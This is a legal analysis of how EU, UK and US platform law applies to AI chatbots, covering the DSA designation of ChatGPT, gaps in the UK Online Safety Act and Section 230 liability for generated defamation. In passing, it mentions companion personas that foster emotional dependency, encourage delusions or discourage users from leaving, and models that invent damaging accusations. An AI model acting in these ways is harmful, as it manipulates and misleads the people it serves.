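# How well platform regulation fits conversational AI assistants

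## What platform law assumes and how an AI assistant differs

Platform regulation governs online services that carry other people's material, such as social networks, search engines, marketplaces and file hosts. Its main ideas predate AI assistants, or chatbots, which use a language model to answer users in conversation. An assistant composes its own replies, usually for one person in private, and some assistants now also act for the user, for example by buying things. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, reports in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) that two thirds of British adults use them too, and that both age groups turn to them for companionship. Regulators and courts in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States now have to decide how far the older law applies to these services, and legislators have to decide whether to extend it or write new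 law.

### Intermediaries and the bargain over liability

An intermediary service transmits, stores or helps people find information that someone else supplied. EU law sorts these services by technical function. A "mere conduit" passes information along, as an internet provider or direct messaging service does. A "caching" service keeps temporary copies of information to transmit it more efficiently, and a "hosting" service stores what users ask it to store. *Who does the DSA apply to?*, guidance from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists cloud providers, online marketplaces and social media as hosts. Hosts that also disseminate their users' information to the public at the users' request belong to a narrower class, online platforms. A social network is therefore an online platform, but a private cloud folder is only hosting.

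Such services handle far more material than their staff could read. If the law made them liable for every defamatory post or counterfeit listing, they would be safest carrying much less. American and European legislators therefore limited the services' liability for what users supply and left the users liable for it.

In the EU, a host keeps this protection only if it acts quickly to remove or block specific illegal content once it learns of it. A general awareness that some users store illegal things does not count as knowledge, and governments may not require a host to monitor everything it holds. According to the recitals (the explanatory preamble) of the EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022), this arrangement, which dates from a 2000 directive, has allowed many new services to emerge and grow. Under the same recitals, a provider cannot rely on the protection if it plays an active role that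 gives it knowledge of the information or control over it, or if it supplied the information itself.

Duties of care and transparency came later. The EU and the UK now require services to assess and reduce the risks that arise from their own systems. Larger services must also publish information about how they operate. These duties add to the liability rules rather than replace them, so a company can be fined for a poor risk assessment without being liable for any particular post. In *Digital Services Act (DSA)*, Keller and Barata describe the EU law as a source of both immunities and obligations.

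The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers intermediary services offered to people in the EU, even if the provider is based elsewhere. It has applied to all such services since 17 February 2024, according to European Sources Online. Its duties increase with the type and size of the service. The strictest duties apply to very large online platforms and search engines (VLOPs and VLOSEs), which the European Commission designates once they reach 45 million average monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, well-being and elections. Fines can reach 6% of annual revenue. The Commission designated ChatGPT a VLOSE on 31 August 2026, and the extra duties are due to apply by January 2027, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

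The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* (OSA) imposes duties of care on search services and on user-to-user services, where a user may encounter content that another user generated, uploaded or shared. Separate rules cover services that publish pornography. Providers must assess the risk of illegal content, design their services to reduce that risk, and remove illegal content when they become aware of it. Where children are likely to use a service, the provider must also protect them from some lawful material, such as content that encourages self-harm. Ofcom enforces the Act and can fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to the UK government's explainer *Online Safety Act* (2025). The Act targets companies' systems, and Ofcom explains in *Online safety rules* that it does not require companies to remove particular posts. Some chatbots fall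 outside the Act, and in December 2026 ministers opened a consultation on closing this gap.

Under Section 230, a US federal provision of 1996, an online service does not count as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The provision also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Unlike the EU exemption, it does not require services to remove material after notice to keep their protection. Ryan (2024), in *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*, traces how courts extended it from AOL's message boards to the algorithms that personalise social media feeds. The limit that matters most for assistants, noted in the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230*, is that a provider can still be liable for information it has developed itself. The provision contains almost nothing like the European duties of care, and its one obligation on providers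 is to tell customers that parental-control tools are commercially available.

### How an assistant produces a reply

An AI assistant is built around a language model, a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. *An overview of the Gemini app*, Google's account of its own assistant, gives the example of "peanut butter and", where "jelly" is a more likely next word than "shoelace". The software often allows some less probable choices, so the same question can get different answers. Google describes language models as "neither information databases nor deterministic information retrieval systems".

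Further training turns this predictor into an assistant that answers questions. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. They then collect human ratings of competing answers, use the ratings to train a second model that scores responses, and adjust the first model until its responses score well. This process tunes the model towards answers that people tend to prefer, which are not necessarily the most accurate ones.

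When a user sends a message, the provider's software assembles a text for the model to continue. This text usually opens with instructions from the provider that the user does not normally see. The instructions may set the assistant's name and tone, the subjects it should refuse and the tools it can use. Providers also train models to follow rules of conduct. Google's *Our approach* shows how specific these rules can be. If a user asks for arguments that the moon landing was fake, Gemini should explain why the claim is not factual and then, for context, give some popular arguments for it. If a user asks about the Tide Pod challenge, in which people bite into laundry detergent capsules, Gemini should give a general explanation and a warning, without detailed instructions.

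The conversation so far comes after the instructions. The software resends it with each new message because the model retains nothing between replies. Many assistants also add stored memory, meaning notes or extracts from earlier sessions, such as the user's job or a bereavement the user mentioned weeks ago.

If a question seems to need it, the assistant can run a web search or open a file, and the software adds the results to the text the model processes. Engineers call this retrieval augmentation. Google acknowledges that errors can arise in the search query, in the model's interpretation of the results, or in how the reply uses them. A similar mechanism lets models call on other software. Built In's *What Is Google Gemini?* describes Gemini models that combine reasoning, memory and such calls to complete multistep tasks for the user. An assistant that takes actions this way is an AI agent.

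The model then writes a reply. According to Google's account, last updated in July 2024, its model drafts several versions, a safety check screens each against policy guidelines, and the system ranks those that pass and displays the best. Other providers handle this last stage differently, and some show the words as the model produces them while a filter runs alongside. In either case, the reply did not exist until the user asked for it. Its wording comes from the training text, the provider's choices, the user's messages and any pages a search found.

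Products that share this machinery can differ a good deal in what surrounds it, and the law often turns on those surroundings. Four examples will serve throughout:

- A general assistant answers questions on any subject and searches the web when a question calls for it, as ChatGPT does.
- A companion app offers a persona for a continuing emotional relationship, with no web search and no means for users to share anything with one another.
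- An embedded chatbot works inside a social network, where users can post its output for others to see, as Grok does on X.
- A shopping agent compares products, chooses a seller, places the order and pays.

### Five assumptions

The DSA, the OSA and Section 230 differ in structure but are based on much the same assumptions about what an online service is. There are five of these assumptions, and some are written into the statutes more firmly than others.

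Platform law's most basic assumption is that someone other than the provider wrote the content. Article 3 of the DSA, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope and definitions* reproduces, defines hosting as storing information that a user provided. It also defines "content moderation" as dealing with material from users, so a company that filters its own model's output is not moderating content in the DSA's sense. Section 230 likewise depends on the information coming from "another" provider. An assistant's reply fits this assumption badly because the company's own model composed it. João Pedro Quintais, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, describes ChatGPT in The Next Web's *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (2026) as a hybrid of search engine, online platform and something closer to a publisher of its own content. These functions can mix within a single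 answer. A general assistant may quote a newspaper accurately in one sentence and invent a fact in the next, and a user may have dictated most of a text that the model only polished.

Platform law also assumes an audience. The DSA defines dissemination to the public as making information available to a potentially unlimited number of third parties, so its recitals leave email and private messaging outside the category of online platforms. The British test is looser. Section 3 of the OSA, reproduced in Eduverse's *Regulated services*, requires only that the service have a function through which another user could encounter the content, whether or not anyone does. The companion app fails even this test because no other user can encounter the content. The embedded chatbot is easier to classify, because Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) treats its output like any other user's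 content once a user posts it. Neither definition describes how an assistant reaches large numbers of people. One model answers millions of users separately, so a flaw in it can recur across many conversations even if no user shares its output.

A third assumption is that a service influences its users largely through ranking, as social networks and search engines do. The DSA defines a recommender system as one that suggests specific information to users or determines its order and prominence. The UK government's explainer gives the example of an algorithm that repeatedly pushes content to a child in large volumes over a short time. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the DSA's concern with amplification and curation applies directly to how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. That is persuasive for a general assistant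 when it searches, but much less relevant to the companion app, which has no stock of other people's items to put in order. The companion app influences users through the warmth of its words, what it leaves out, whether it agrees with them and how it responds when they want to stop. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, named emotional dependency and manipulative or addictive design among the chatbot risks that she thinks escape the law's strongest obligations. The shopping agent differs from both, since it may complete a purchase without showing the user a list.

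Notice and removal procedures assume that content comes in separate items that stay available long enough for someone to find them, report them and have them taken down. No definition requires this, but the procedures make little sense without it. A notice under the DSA must be precise enough for a diligent company to identify the illegal content, and authorities issue orders against "specific items". Assistants do leave records. Google, for example, keeps past Gemini conversations and lets users delete them or create public links to them, and a conversation with a public link is quite like a post. But deleting a transcript doesn't change the model, which remains as likely as before to write something similar for the next person who asks. To prevent that, the provider has to change the training, the instructions or the filters, and because the output varies, it will have trouble showing that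 the change has worked in every case.

Finally, platform law relies on people outside the company being able to see what happens on the service. Users report posts, journalists follow campaigns and researchers collect public data, which the DSA gives them a right to access. Outsiders can see far less of what happens on an assistant. "Chatbots talk to one person, in private, often for hours at a time," the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (2026) said when it opened the British consultation, adding that this makes harm harder for parents to see and for regulators to find. The difference from social media is one of degree, since a personalised feed is also hard to see from outside, even when every post in it is public. Outsiders can also learn a good deal by putting test questions to an assistant, but a new test account has none of the history or stored memory that shapes the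 replies to someone who has confided in a companion app for months.

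## Which legal category an AI assistant falls into

Most duties in the DSA and the OSA depend on a service's category. Before a regulator can require an assistant's provider to assess risks or give researchers access to its data, it must classify the assistant under one of those categories, which legislators wrote with older services in mind. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, describes the European Commission's recent decisions as applying fixed statutory definitions to services that have changed considerably since those definitions were written.

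### How the DSA defines its categories

Hosting is one of the DSA's three kinds of intermediary service. Article 3 defines a hosting service as one that stores "information provided by, and at the request of, a recipient of the service". "Recipient" is the DSA's word for a user, so the user must both provide the information and ask the service to store it.

EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* defines an online platform as a host that also disseminates its users' information to the public. It makes an exception where this dissemination is only "a minor and purely ancillary feature" of another service, or a minor function of the main one. The exception applies only if users cannot, for objective and technical reasons, use the feature without the other service, and the provider did not combine the two to escape the regulation. The recitals give the comments section of an online newspaper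 as an example.

Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)* reproduces the test for "dissemination to the public", which is availability to "a potentially unlimited number of third parties". Recital 14 explains that users in general must be able to reach the information easily, without further action by the person who supplied it. Under this test, a post on an open forum is public even if nobody reads it, but a post in a closed group is not public if a person decides who may join.

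Article 3(j) defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users enter queries on any subject, as a keyword, a voice request, a phrase "or other input". The service must search "in principle, all websites", or all websites in a particular language, and return results "in any format" in which the user can find information related to the request.

### The case for calling ChatGPT a search engine

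The argument that ChatGPT meets this definition has four premises:

1. ChatGPT accepts queries on any subject.
2. It can search, in principle, all websites.
3. It returns results in a format that contains information related to the query.
4. It is an intermediary service.

The premise about queries is the easiest to accept, since a typed prompt is plainly a "phrase or other input". The definition covers a service that "allows" searches, so other uses do not disqualify it, just as Google Search is still a search engine when someone uses it as a calculator. Many ChatGPT prompts are not queries, such as requests to shorten a letter or practise a job interview. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites a figure of 46% for the share of queries in which ChatGPT uses its search function.

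Whether ChatGPT can search "all websites" depends on whether its search function is on. With search on, it draws on outside search providers and material that OpenAI's partners supply directly, and publishers can keep their pages out of the results with the same kind of tags they use for Google. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that the words "in principle" allow for such gaps, because Google indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages. That seems right, because no search engine would meet the definition if opt-outs and paywalls disqualified a service.

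Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that ChatGPT would qualify as a search engine even without web access. Training compresses patterns from much of the internet into the model's parameters (the numerical values that determine its output), and some research suggests that models retrieve facts in a way that resembles looking them up. On this view, the difference between consulting an index and consulting a model is a technical detail, and both serve people who want to know something. But a model answering from its parameters does not search any website, or even a stored copy of one, and Lorente and Gardhouse accept that nobody can any longer attribute this knowledge to specific sources. They also rely on recital 119 of the AI Act, the EU's separate law on AI systems, which describes a chatbot acting as a search engine. That chatbot, however, "performs searches of, in principle, all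 websites" and then combines the results with what it already holds, so the recital mainly supports the case for ChatGPT with search on.

The strongest support for the argument is the phrase "in any format", which covers a written summary as readily as a list of links. Google and Bing now include generated summaries in their results. *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?* (Jahangir, 2025) quotes Joan Barata, a visiting law professor at Católica University in Porto, who was not persuaded. He said regulators would need to separate tools that purely assist a search from "the delivery of elaborated answers, even if originally based on search". His distinction has some force when a long reply bases one sentence on two web pages and the model supplies the rest. However, Article 3(j) does not limit how far a provider may process its results, and such a limit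 would put Google's summaries in doubt too.

*Searching for Answers* (Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi, Verfassungsblog, 2026) argues that the DSA's purpose requires a functional reading of the law. It notes that the Commission took a "functional approach" to the term "provider" when it fined X in December 2025, and it cites a survey in which publishers expected their search traffic to fall by 43% over three years. A decision about who counts as a provider is weak support for a view on what counts as a search engine. The traffic figures are a good reason to regulate assistants, but they don't show that the existing definition of a search engine already covers them. Under Article 33, designation depends on the number of users, not on a finding of systemic risk as the article suggests, and the duty to assess risks follows from designation.

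### Whether an assistant is an intermediary

The premise that ChatGPT is an intermediary is the hardest to establish. Article 3(j) makes every search engine an intermediary service, but the list of three kinds of intermediary service does not include search engines. During the negotiations, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to list them separately and give them the same liability protection as caching services, but the final law does not include this. Lorente and Gardhouse infer that search engines must belong to one of the three existing kinds and choose hosting, though they acknowledge that legal scholars have reached no consensus. The omission could also reflect a compromise that left the question to the courts.

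Their argument for hosting is that people who use search engines or ChatGPT implicitly ask these services to store what they type. Search engines keep queries to personalise results, and ChatGPT keeps whole conversations, which users reopen and continue weeks later. Recital 14 gives this argument some support. It mentions a "direct request" in connection with dissemination but not storage, so an indirect request may be enough for storage.

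The Verfassungsblog article argues that because chatbots use stored feedback to tailor their results, this storage "should be interpreted as falling under the category of a hosting service". This is the article's weak point. It gives no reason to think that users request the storage, which mainly serves the provider's own purpose of improving or personalising its product. The same reasoning would also apply to online banks and weather apps, which remember their users' preferences but which few people would call hosting services.

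Both versions face an objection from Hacker and colleagues, whose 2023 work Lorente and Gardhouse discuss: with a large generative AI model (LGAIM), "it is the LGAIM, not the user, who produces the text." Lorente and Gardhouse accept this for the model's output and base their case on prompts and other material that users upload. ChatGPT would then, oddly, be an intermediary because of what users type and a search engine because of what it writes back to them.

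Nothing in Article 3 forbids that combination, and ChatGPT is not the only service that is hard to classify. The Commission designated Google Search and Bing in 2023 although scholars had not agreed which kind of intermediary a search engine is. The Commission could argue more simply that legislators evidently regarded search engines as intermediaries, so a service that does the same job is one too. This argument works well when ChatGPT finds and relays what other people have published, but it gives no reason to treat ChatGPT as an intermediary when it composes a reply from its training alone. Barata's doubt was broader, because he thought a service such as ChatGPT did not seem to fit any of the three kinds.

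OpenAI's compliance page, *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, offers users a form for reporting illegal content under Article 16, which applies to hosting services. The form is some evidence that ChatGPT is a hosting service, but it doesn't amount to an admission that generating private replies counts as hosting, because ChatGPT also stores things that users make and share.

### Custom GPTs and the platform category

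ChatGPT could also be classified as an online platform because of what its users make and share. Paying users can build "custom GPTs", versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and uploaded documents, and publish them in a searchable catalogue open to any registered user. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that this meets the definition because a user supplies the material, ChatGPT stores it at the user's request, and an unlimited number of strangers can find it. They would therefore classify ChatGPT as both a search engine and a platform.

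They do not extend this to conversations that users share by link. Anyone with the link can read such a conversation, but ChatGPT has no public directory of shared conversations, so the user still has to pass the link on. A public gallery or a search function would change the result. They note that Meta has already introduced assistant features that publish users' conversations.

The argument based on custom GPTs is sound, but OpenAI could invoke the exception for minor features. A custom GPT cannot run outside ChatGPT, and the catalogue may account for only a small part of what people do there. OpenAI has not published user numbers for the catalogue, so nobody outside the company knows how small that part is. Without those numbers, the Commission would also have struggled to show that 45 million people a month used ChatGPT as a platform.

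The Next Web gives another reason for avoiding the platform label. The label is associated with safe harbour, which protects hosts from liability for other people's content, so using it might have implied that the model's output was third-party material. But the platform and search engine labels differ less than this suggests. A search engine is also an intermediary by definition, and to qualify for the DSA's liability exemptions, a provider must meet separate conditions, whatever label the Commission has given its service.

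### The decision of 31 August 2026

In its press release, the European Commission described ChatGPT as an AI system that can respond to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and concluded from this that it is a "hybrid service" that meets the DSA's definition of a search engine. The release contains no further reasoning and does not specify which kind of intermediary ChatGPT is or what the rest of the hybrid service consists of.

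This was a first for an AI chatbot, and it followed a change in the Commission's position. In October 2025 the Commission told Jahangir that a language model could come under the DSA if a company integrated it into a service that was already designated. Later, a Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* compared ChatGPT to a search engine because ChatGPT can send people to a website if they ask. The source said the conclusion would have been different for an assistant built into a social network, as Grok is.

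The figures OpenAI has reported for ChatGPT's search function are all well above the threshold of 45 million monthly EU users. The average was 120.4 million for the six months to September 2025, 159.1 million for the six months to March 2026, and 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that the Commission's list shows 364 million for Google Search and 119 million for Bing. Companies calculate these figures themselves, and the Commission publishes them without endorsing their methods.

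An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was preparing to meet the additional requirements, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). The label can hardly have surprised OpenAI, since its own transparency reports had treated ChatGPT as subject to the general duties of search engines since 2024, as Vermeulen and Lemoine point out. Designation adds stricter duties, including the risk assessments, annual independent audits and a public repository of advertisements. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The Commission supervises it together with the Irish regulator, because ChatGPT's EU establishment is in Dublin.

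Being a search engine can also bring advantages under EU law. The Digital Markets Act, a separate law that restrains the most powerful technology companies, has its own definition of "search engine". Search Engine Journal reports that, under a Commission decision of July 2026, chatbots with search functions that meet this definition can qualify for access to Google's search data. The same law could later impose burdens on OpenAI. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI's designation as a "gatekeeper" no longer looks far-fetched, although the test is harder to meet.

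Other assistants that search the web have much the same legal features as ChatGPT, and the law firm Burges Salmon, in *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, advises providers with a substantial EU audience to treat designation as a matter of "when". That is too strong for services well below 45 million users. For those near the line, designation could depend on how users are counted. OpenAI counts only users of its search features, whereas Lorente and Gardhouse would count everyone, because ChatGPT triggers searches automatically. An assistant with 60 million monthly EU users that runs web searches for 40 million of them would be a very large search engine by their method but not by OpenAI's. The Commission may also have to ask for the figures, since a company that does not regard its assistant as a search engine has little reason to publish them.

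### Conversations that involve no search

The decision leaves open how much of ChatGPT it covers. The Next Web, relaying a report by Politico, gives the example of a local election. The DSA should apply if a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates, but it may not apply if the user then discusses whom to vote for, even though misinformation could appear in either exchange.

The narrow reading is defensible. Under Recital 15 of the DSA, if a company offers some services that the regulation covers and others that it doesn't, the rules apply only to the covered ones. The Commission has also designated parts of services before. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messaging. WhatsApp was designated a very large platform in January 2026 because of its Channels feature, which had 51.7 million monthly users according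 to PPC Land.

The comparison with messaging apps is imperfect. Someone who leaves a private WhatsApp chat to read a Channel can see that they have moved to another part of the app. A ChatGPT user stays in one conversation while the software decides, message by message, whether to run a search. Search results from an earlier reply can also shape a later one that involves no new search. To apply the narrow reading, a regulator would have to divide the conversation about the election into regulated and unregulated replies, even though one model wrote all of them.

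According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They suggest that even if the chat function is not part of the search engine, OpenAI may have to assess it as a "related system". When the user has turned search off, the narrow reading fits the text of Article 3(j) better. When search is available and the assistant chooses when to use it, treating the whole conversation as part of the service is easier to defend and much easier to supervise. Neither reading has come before a court yet.

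### How the UK classifies the same services

The OSA does not require a service to be an intermediary, which removes the most difficult step in the European argument. Its definition of a search engine is also wider. Section 229 covers any function that lets people search more than one website or database. An assistant that consults a few chosen news sites would therefore be a search service in the UK, but would fail the EU's "all websites" test.

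The category of user-to-user service is also broad, because a service can qualify even if only a tiny share of its content comes from users. An assistant can enter the category by adding a group chat. The basic duties apply regardless of a company's size or number of users. The duties on illegal content have been in force since 17 March 2025 and those on protecting children since 25 July 2025.

Ofcom's guidance applies these definitions to chatbots function by function. Under the guidance, a chatbot comes under the Act if it lets users share content with one another, searches more than one website or database, or can generate pornographic material. Ofcom also treats chatbots that users build and offer to other users as user-generated content. What a companion persona writes can therefore count as user-generated content if a user created the persona and published it on the app. The private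 replies of an identical persona created by the company do not count, because under section 55 a bot can be a user only if the provider does not control it.

A service can therefore fall under the Act without having all its replies regulated. A companion app that adds a public forum becomes a user-to-user service, and its provider must deal with illegal posts in the forum, but the company's own persona may go on talking to each user in private much as before. The position of general assistants is similarly uncertain, because a search service's duties concern "search content", broadly what people may encounter in or through search results, and a reply produced without a search is hard to describe in those terms. It is therefore unclear in the UK too how far regulation covers plain chat.

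### The British gap and the power to close it

A standalone companion app, with no web search and no sharing between users, can meet at most one of Ofcom's three criteria. If it cannot produce pornographic material, the OSA imposes no duties on its provider, regardless of how many people use it or how young or unwell they are. Ofcom ran into the same limit over the sexualised images that Grok produced. It could investigate X, but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok app.

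The pornography rules are the only part of the Act that deals directly with material a provider itself generates. Since 17 January 2025, they have required highly effective age checks to keep children from seeing pornography. Early in 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation under these rules into whether Novi, the company behind the companion service Joi.com, had such checks in place. The case shows that a companion service can come under the Act even if its users share no content with each other. However, the rules do not cover text-only pornography or a persona that encourages a user's delusions or discourages the user from leaving.

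Ministers announced in February 2026 that they would make all chatbot providers comply with the OSA's duties on illegal content. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 then gave them the power to amend the OSA by regulations to deal with illegal AI-generated content. Ministers must draft these regulations and put them before Parliament, and in December 2026 they were still consulting on how to close the gap. Until regulations take effect, the companion app is not covered by these duties. Extending the duties would also leave out much of what worries people about such apps, including emotional dependence, because it is lawful.

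### The four services under both laws

| Service | EU: Digital Services Act | UK: Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant with web search | Online search engine, and a very large one from 45 million monthly EU users; chat without search is unsettled | Search service; also user-to-user if users can share content with one another |
| Companion app | Neither search engine nor online platform; at most a host for what users type | Outside the Act unless it can generate pornographic images or other non-text pornography |
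| Embedded chatbot on a social network | Feature of an online platform | Feature of a user-to-user service; output counts as user content once a user posts it |
| Shopping agent | Search engine only if it can search the web at large | Search service if it searches more than one website or database |

How EU law classifies the companion app depends on the disputed argument about stored prompts. If Lorente and Gardhouse are right, its provider is a host and must offer a way to report illegal content. But those duties concern information that users supply, so they would cover what a user types to the persona but not the persona's replies. Small changes to the product matter more than this dispute. For example, adding a public catalogue of user-made characters would make the app start to look like an online platform in the EU and make it a user-to-user service in the UK.

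A shopping agent that compares prices at six partner shops is a search service in the UK but not a search engine in the EU. It is unlikely to be an online marketplace under the DSA either, because a marketplace stores sellers' listings at their request, and this agent only visits the sellers' own sites. An agent that works from a single retailer's catalogue falls outside the search category in both places, even though it may choose the product and spend the user's money.

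## Who is legally responsible for generated statements

A service's category determines its provider's duties to regulators, but separate rules determine who is liable when a reply harms someone, for example by falsely accusing a company of fraud. When a user posts such an accusation on a social network, the victim can sue the user, but American and European law largely protect the network. An assistant's provider would like the same protection, but the accusation was generated by its own model rather than written by a user.

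### What Section 230 requires

A company that relies on the main rule in Section 230, subsection (c)(1), must show that it provides or uses an "interactive computer service", that the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of information, and that the information came from "another information content provider". Any online assistant is an interactive computer service, and a defamation claim always treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, so the dispute for chatbots is about where the information came from.

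The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. One statement can have several content providers, and a company that is partly responsible for creating it cannot attribute it wholly to someone else.

A literal reading of "in part" could remove protection from any website that tidies up a user's post. Courts avoid this with the material-contribution test, under which a service loses protection only if it materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* (Villanueva, 2026) explains the leading case, *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*. A flat-sharing site required its users to answer discriminatory questions, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the site had materially contributed to the alleged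 illegality of the resulting profiles. The site kept its protection for an "Additional Comments" box, where users could write what they liked. The court also explained that an operator who corrects the spelling in a user's message stays protected, but one who deletes the "not" from "did not steal the artwork" loses protection, because the deletion creates the libel.

### Whether the provider is the author

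The case against immunity is that the reply did not exist until the model composed it, and the provider trained and instructed the model, so the provider is at least partly responsible for creating the reply. Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron whom Brown (2026) quotes in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, calls chatbots "tightly controlled, expressive systems reflecting the intentions of their developers". That overstates providers' control, since they cannot predict every reply. But the statute's test is responsibility for creating the information, and a company can be responsible for a product without foreseeing all of its outputs.

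Baughman (2026), in *Defamation by chatbot*, adds that immunity would leave the victim of an accusation invented by a model with nobody to sue. The victim of a defamatory post can at least in theory sue the person who wrote it, but a model's accusation has no human author. Baughman has a stake in the question because her firm represents the claimant in a defamation suit against Google.

Defenders of immunity can argue that a model's output is a remix of third-party information, because everything in the model comes from text that other people wrote. The law professor Eugene Volokh responds, and Baughman agrees, that people also build their sentences from words they found elsewhere, yet the law still holds them liable for libel. Some precedent also supports this response. Villanueva notes that in *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data*, a federal appeals court refused protection where a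 company's own processing of public records had allegedly produced the errors. Goldman, in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, reports a 2025 ruling that the data broker LiveRamp was a content provider of the dossiers it had compiled on people. The remix argument is much stronger when the assistant merely repeats a false claim that was already on a web page.

Providers can also argue that the user is responsible. Someone who asks for a false and damaging story about a neighbour has plainly helped to create it, and Miers finds it hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately bypasses reasonable safeguards. OpenAI's terms of use make users responsible for their outputs, according to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*. xAI, the company behind Grok, has sued a user while defending other cases that seek to hold it responsible for what Grok generates, according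 to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. But most prompts supply a subject and not the damaging words. If a user asks who a radio presenter is and the assistant replies that he embezzled money, the user did not contribute to the defamatory part. Even if both contributed, the company is a content provider alongside the user, because Section 230's definition includes anyone responsible "in part" for creating the content. The terms of use don't protect the company from a claim by the presenter, who never agreed to them.

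The most developed legal argument for immunity is that the model is a neutral tool. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, point out that a generative tool works the same way whether or not its user has a lawful purpose. Courts have used that reasoning to protect tools that suggest keywords or target audiences, even where the company knew that some customers used them to promote unlawful content. But in those cases a customer wrote or selected the words. The comment box on Roommates.com was neutral because it was empty, whereas a model supplies the sentences, even if it works the same way for lawful and unlawful output.

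Finally, the chatbot itself does not qualify as the "other" content provider, because the definition covers a "person or entity" and the law does not recognise a chatbot as either. Treating it as one would also mean that immunity would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone", as Volokh warned in a passage Brown quotes.

Under the statute's wording, the case against immunity is strong for anything damaging that the model adds, but weak for what it only relays. Public statements by Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote the law, fit this reading. Cox said in 2023 that when ChatGPT creates content that someone later challenges as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense," and Wyden took the same view that year. When the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch observed in passing that artificial intelligence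 now generates poetry and polemics, which goes beyond picking or digesting other people's content, and suggested that this would not be protected.

None of these remarks binds a court. Cox and Wyden spoke 27 years after Congress passed the law, and legislators' later recollections are weak evidence of what Congress meant. Gorsuch's comment shows only how one judge was inclined to read the text, and the Court later decided *Gonzalez* without interpreting Section 230.

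The industry has not been consistent either. Semafor reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he did not think Section 230 was "even the right framework". OpenAI has since invoked Section 230 in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, according to *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*.

Congress has not settled who is legally responsible for generated statements. In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed excluding generative AI from Section 230 altogether, but Senator Ted Cruz objected and blocked the bill, as Nolan (2025) reports in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*. Brown opposes a blanket exclusion because small companies might withdraw useful products. Miers expects generative AI to eventually need its own immunity, designed for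 text with mixed authorship.

### The nearest American rulings

The most relevant decisions concern advertising. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest sued over scam advertisements that used his likeness. He alleged that Meta's tools had optimised the advertisements' appearance to attract engagement. The federal district court for Northern California declined to dismiss the case, because it considered the extent of Meta's contribution a question of fact.

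The same court went further on 24 March 2026 in *Bouck v. Meta*, where victims of an investment scam alleged that the scammers had made their advertisements with Meta's generative AI. The judge imagined scammers asking for an advertisement that promises astronomical weekly returns, and the tool writing new copy that begins "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" In that case, he wrote, the fraudulent wording would not have come from the scammers: "it was all Meta". Baran and colleagues consider this unprecedented in the Ninth Circuit. They contrast it with *Suddeth v. Meta*, decided the same day, which they cite for the rule that a platform stays protected if its AI only maximises engagement with someone else's advertisement.

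They also attach great weight to the judge's description of Meta as a possible creator of the advertisements and not just a contributor. They argue that a contributor is liable only if it knew about the wrongdoing, while a creator may be liable for false advertising without knowing about it. This distinction may matter less than they think, because losing Section 230 protection only deprives Meta of a defence. What state of mind the claimant must prove still depends on the law behind each claim. *Bouck* is also an early ruling in which the judge assumed the allegations were true, and it does not bind other courts.

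According to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), the same district court found in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) that X did not lose its protection by using generative AI to moderate users' content. That is consistent with *Bouck*, since a model used to decide whether to remove a post has not written it.

*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) is a more doubtful guide. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendation of a "Blackout Challenge" video to a child, because a feed that TikTok's algorithm curates can be TikTok's own expression. By that reasoning, a paragraph that a company's chatbot composes must also be the company's own speech. But a New York appeals court rejected this approach in *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), as Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) notes, and warned of practically unlimited liability for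 third-party content. The disagreement will matter less for chatbots than for feeds. Because other people made the videos, a court could hold that Section 230 protects TikTok's recommendations but not a chatbot's sentences.

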